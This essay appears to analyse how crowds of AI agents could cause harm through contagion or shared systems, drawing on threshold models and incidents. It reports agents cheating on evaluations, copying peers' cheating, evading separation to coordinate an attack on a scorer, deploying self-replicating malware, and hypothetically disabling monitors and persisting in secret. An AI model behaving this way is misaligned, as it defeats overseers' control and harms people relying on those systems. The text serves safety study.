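Reward hacking poses a more serious challenge to the first premise. If a model seeks a high score in every task, we could describe that as a goal it holds across contexts. Anderson instead classes strong reward-seeking as context-dependent, with good reason. A high score on one task doesn't improve the agent's score on another, so the agent has no reason to wait or prepare. But thousands of score-seeking agents with the same kind of task seek very similar outcomes, so their misbehaviour already pushes in a similar direction even though they lack a lasting common goal.

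### Can developers keep agents apart?

Running every agent separately would make the second premise false. OpenAI intended to do this in July, but the agents used a software store to post messages to one another. Stronger barriers may work for tests, but many useful agents have to share files and build on one another's results.

Harris and Topaz derive a limit on how much an institution can coordinate while staying safe. In their model, each member acts harmfully once the total pressure on them reaches a threshold. Rules, norms and superiors supply a constant part of that pressure. If a member's threshold is 10 and this baseline pressure is 7, peers need to add only 3. Members who coordinate must respond to one another, which exposes them to peer pressure. The institution stays safe only if this exposure is too small to bring its most vulnerable member to their threshold.

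An impossible task that an AI agent has to pass could act as baseline pressure. Setting fairer tasks might then help as much as cutting off communication. But the trade-off is strict only if the same influence spreads both useful work and bad behaviour. An agent that used its colleagues' code but ignored their cheating would avoid the trade-off, and some models in the cheating experiments came close to doing this.

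### Would agents join in something plainly terrible?

Only some models copy a peer's cheating. Even those that do may not copy an act that could kill people, which is far more serious than a rigged programming test.

Magistrali and Shani's results support this doubt. They wrote six versions of their security alert, with evidence ranging from clearly suspicious to clearly innocent. When the evidence was clear, groups without attackers settled near the choice a single agent already preferred. Interaction made a large difference only in two borderline versions. If the same is true elsewhere, peers may sway an agent on a close decision without persuading it to do something obviously monstrous.

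But a harmful project may not look monstrous to any agent working on it. Anderson describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers used Claude to split the operation into harmless-looking tasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. People directed that campaign, but agents that divide up work among themselves could hide the whole project from one another in the same way, without intending to. And in July, many agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

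Magistrali and Shani's results are also evidence against a runaway cascade. The slope of their fitted response curve is at most 0.904, and a slope that stays below 1 allows only one equilibrium. However, the uncertainty range for that maximum extends above 1, so they could not rule out a second equilibrium in which most agents misbehave.

### Riots rarely topple states

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. In 2005 rioting spread to more than 800 French municipalities in three weeks, but the French state kept functioning. Rioters mostly damage what is nearby and then go home. A protest can bring down a government when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, as in the revolutions Kuran studied, but whether this happens depends on who joins as well as how many people do.

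Scattered misconduct has another weakness, which is that some of it cancels out. Suppose 1,000 agents each estimate a price, and each is typically wrong by $2, in a random direction. If their errors are independent, the average of all the estimates will typically be wrong by only 6 cents. More generally, the variance of the average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

where σ² is the variance of one agent's error, n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. If ρ is just 0.1, the typical error of the average rises from 6 cents to 64 cents. Adding more agents hardly reduces it, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found the same contrast when they averaged repeated answers from one model: variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed as it was.

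Destruction does not cancel in this way, because an agent that deletes one file does not restore the file another agent deleted. But the destruction may still be too scattered to break anything important. Suppose a company has 100 services, each of which will fail if at least ten agents attack it. If 60 agents each pick a service at random, the chance that any service fails is about one in 20 million. If all 60 pick the same service, it will fail, with 50 more attackers than necessary.

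Agents with opposing aims may also fight one another. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents working on the same code had conflicting instructions about which programming language to convert it to. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. This suggests that such agents are less likely to form a united front, but their conflict can still harm people who need the code.

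### What could join the acts together

A shared target is one answer. The July agents posted a working attack method where hundreds of others could use it, and most of them sought information about the same scorer. But working together does not always make agents much more capable. Anderson cites Anthropic's finding that a coordinated group discovered about as many software flaws as separate agents given the same computation. Anderson still expects coordination to help more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and one agent's discovery can complete another's.

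Shared infrastructure can also combine separate acts, even when nobody has chosen a target. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to this "flash crash" by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. The programs had no common plan, but their trades combined because they all used, and reacted to, the same market.

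Errors can also accumulate when agents work one after another. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At the start, the model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions from the articles, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. Each step lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which would be easy to overlook in a test of one rewrite. A chain of agents passes on random errors that averaging many independent answers would remove.

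None of these examples comes near a catastrophe. To cause one, the agents would need access to something that very many lives depend on, such as power grids, weapons or the development of more powerful AI. Some people fear that agents inside an AI company could disable the systems that monitor them, keep themselves running in secret and influence the training of later models until they control the company. A plan like this takes many steps in the right order over months, so a crowd that forms for an afternoon is poor evidence that agents could carry it out.

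The fourth premise is more plausible for harm that a shared system can do quickly and without long planning. How bad the harm could be depends more on what people have connected the agents to than on how readily the agents copy one another.

### Faster than anyone can stop it

Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherent AI, or a "hot mess", is less likely to surprise people. A system with a consistent hidden goal may cooperate until it turns on us, whereas a hot mess will be obviously unreliable throughout its development. People would have time to fix it or keep it away from anything dangerous. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that incoherence will always be so obvious. The notes also report Sohl-Dickstein's later remark that losing control of a collection of hot messes is a worryingly plausible risk.

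Threshold models give a further reason for doubt, because a group near its tipping point can show only minor, scattered misbehaviour until most of its members join at once. People may also remove the traces of a problem without fixing its cause. For example, OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it moved to a fresh copy of its software store, and agents later set up another.

Whether a warning arrives in time depends on how quickly participation grows compared with how quickly people respond. If the number of misbehaving agents doubles every two hours, a response that takes one hour will face about 1.4 times as many agents as when the alarm went off. If it doubles every ten minutes, the response will face 64 times as many. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which one specially designed image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up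 to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of agents reached doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million.

An automatic safeguard can be just as fast. During the flash crash, a temporary trading halt gave people time to react. Companies can build systems that stop every agent when certain warning signs appear.

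But safeguards can fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that several layers of protection help only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of serious violations. If they miss them independently, only one violation in 1,000 gets past all three. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, as many as 100 in 1,000 do. Anderson therefore recommends running monitors on different models from the agents, ideally from different model families.

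Stopping agents also does not undo what they have done. Hägele and colleagues note that real-world actions are often irreversible, so it may be impossible to correct an error. A one-hour response is fast enough for some harms but far too late for others.

### A thousand copies

The most important difference between a crowd of people and a group of AI agents is that people vary in what it would take for them to join a riot, while thousands of agents may be copies of one model.

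Suppose 1,000 identical agents each have a threshold of 50, meaning they join once 50 others are misbehaving, and each also has a 1% chance of misbehaving on its own. About ten would misbehave on their own, far fewer than 50, so no others would join. Adding one instigator would bring the total to about 11. In Granovetter's crowd, by contrast, thresholds ranged from 0 to 99, and one instigator was enough to bring in everybody.

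Now suppose that a trigger shared by all 1,000 agents, such as an impossible task or a badly worded instruction, raises each agent's chance of misbehaving on its own from 1% to 6%. About 60 do so, and the other 940 join them. The table shows how narrow the margin is when each agent has one chance to act alone.

| Chance that an agent acts alone | Expected number acting alone | Chance that all 1,000 join |
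|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Practically zero |
| 3% | 30 | Less than 0.1% |
| 4% | 40 | 7% |
| 5% | 50 | 52% |
| 6% | 60 | 92% |

Identical agents thus resist a lone instigator but are vulnerable to a shared trigger. Their resistance also depends on misbehaviour disappearing from view. If agents that have misbehaved keep doing so, or their work stays in a shared file, a 1% chance of misbehaving in each round will produce about 59 misbehaving agents after six rounds, enough to draw in the rest without any trigger.

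A stronger trigger may not need contagion. If it makes 60% of the agents misbehave, 600 will do so even if none can see the others, just as Weber's pedestrians all open their umbrellas when it rains. Hammond and colleagues raise this possibility for financial markets, where similar programs might all sell at once in response to the same signal. They add that the problem could become much worse if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of agents. Anderson's examples of shared environments include a company's main code repository and a very common website.

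The argument for a catastrophe that began this way would not need the second and third premises, so its conclusion would be easier to reach. Riots, however, would be irrelevant as evidence for it. A better comparison would be a defect in every car of one model, which can cause crashes all over a country without one crash leading to another.

Copies might even act together because each can predict the others. Hammond and colleagues discuss the idea from decision theory that an agent facing a near-copy of itself can reason that the other will probably make the same choice. In a riot-like situation, an agent might infer that many others are about to cheat before it sees any do so, and expect safety in numbers. The same reasoning could also hold it back, if it infers that all the others will act aggressively if it does.

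Using several models makes it less likely that one trigger will affect every agent. De Marzo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B agents did not get stuck on the opinion about gender that had trapped their Gemma agents. But variety can also supply the intermediate thresholds a cascade needs to spread. Harris and Topaz compare two groups of ten, both with an average threshold of 4.5. If the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 9, all ten members act, but if five members have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, only five act. Two very different models might therefore limit a cascade better than ten slightly different ones.

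### Can a cascade create a goal?

Agents that start with separate aims may develop a common one after they meet. If so, a catastrophe might need a common goal after all, and the agents would acquire it through the cascade.

The July agents showed signs of this. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* cites file names in which agents seem to address commands to "the swarm", although others wrote of "peers" or a "collective" and may have understood the group differently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a sprawling hierarchy that developed its own management rules, neither of which a random collection of rule-breakers would need.

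A harmless example comes from the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies work on assigned goals. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that in January 2026 the goal was to elect a leader, but all the GPT agents went off to run an infrastructure team for the election instead. The agents that replaced the assignment with their own group project were all from one company.

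Hammond and colleagues suggest ascribing a goal to a group when doing so helps predict its behaviour. A termite colony is well described as trying to build a mound, but it makes little sense to say that of one termite. In 2025 they regarded emergent goals among advanced AI agents as speculative and knew of no real example. The July attack now looks like an example, at least for the few days it lasted.

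Anderson argues that such groups will tend to become more ambitious than their members. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others. If agents in the group occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious goals may spread furthest for the same reason. If people keep shutting groups down, those that survive will be the most persistent and best hidden. Anderson calls this second step more speculative, and the July group did not take it but remained focused on its evaluation.

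A temporary goal weakens the claim that catastrophe needs no goal at all, but it does not refute the narrower claim that catastrophe needs no goal that agents hold across contexts. A developer might test each agent, find no persistent hidden goal and declare the model safe. Anderson warns that such safety arguments would fail, because the dangerous goal might not appear until the agents meet.

A defender of persistent goals can fairly reply that a project lasting months needs something to keep it going. If each agent's interest ends with its task, the project will end too unless new agents take it up. They could do so from notes and message boards. The original argument would then be right that a long catastrophe requires lasting direction, but the goal would persist in the group's records rather than in any one agent.

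### Riot-like and crush-like routes

AI agents could cause a disaster by joining in misbehaviour, as rioters do, or through the combined effect of individually acceptable acts, as in a crowd crush.

| | Riot-like route | Crush-like route |
|---|---|---|
| What each agent does | Breaks a rule after seeing others break it | Follows its instructions or makes a small mistake |
| How the acts combine | Agents share methods and choose the same target | Prices, errors or demand build up in a shared system |
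| Common goal | Often a temporary one | None |
| Closest example | The attack on Hugging Face | The 2010 flash crash |
| What might prevent it | Early warnings, fairer tasks, less contact between agents | Spare capacity, speed limits, automatic pauses |

The crush-like route requires very little, as a case from 2011 shows. Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing programs on Amazon that kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. If one program always charges 25% more than the other, and the other always charges 1% less than the first, each round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24. A $50 book then passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Neither program breaks a rule or is designed to produce an absurd price.

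The crush-like route therefore supports the stronger claim that great harm can occur without any common goal, even a temporary one. It doesn't need the first premise either, since the agents may all be doing what their developers want. But the agents don't try to stop people from intervening. Once someone notices a textbook priced at $24 million, they can correct the price, and the programs won't hide the listing or look for another way to restore the high price.

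In a riot-like disaster, agents with a temporary goal may work around people's attempts to stop them, as the July agents worked around attempts to keep them apart. That makes the harm harder to contain, but the harm also depends on agents' willingness to join, which developers can test and perhaps reduce. One kind of disaster could also set off the other. For example, a group of agents might disable a widely used system for a test score, and thousands of well-behaved agents that rely on it could then fail.
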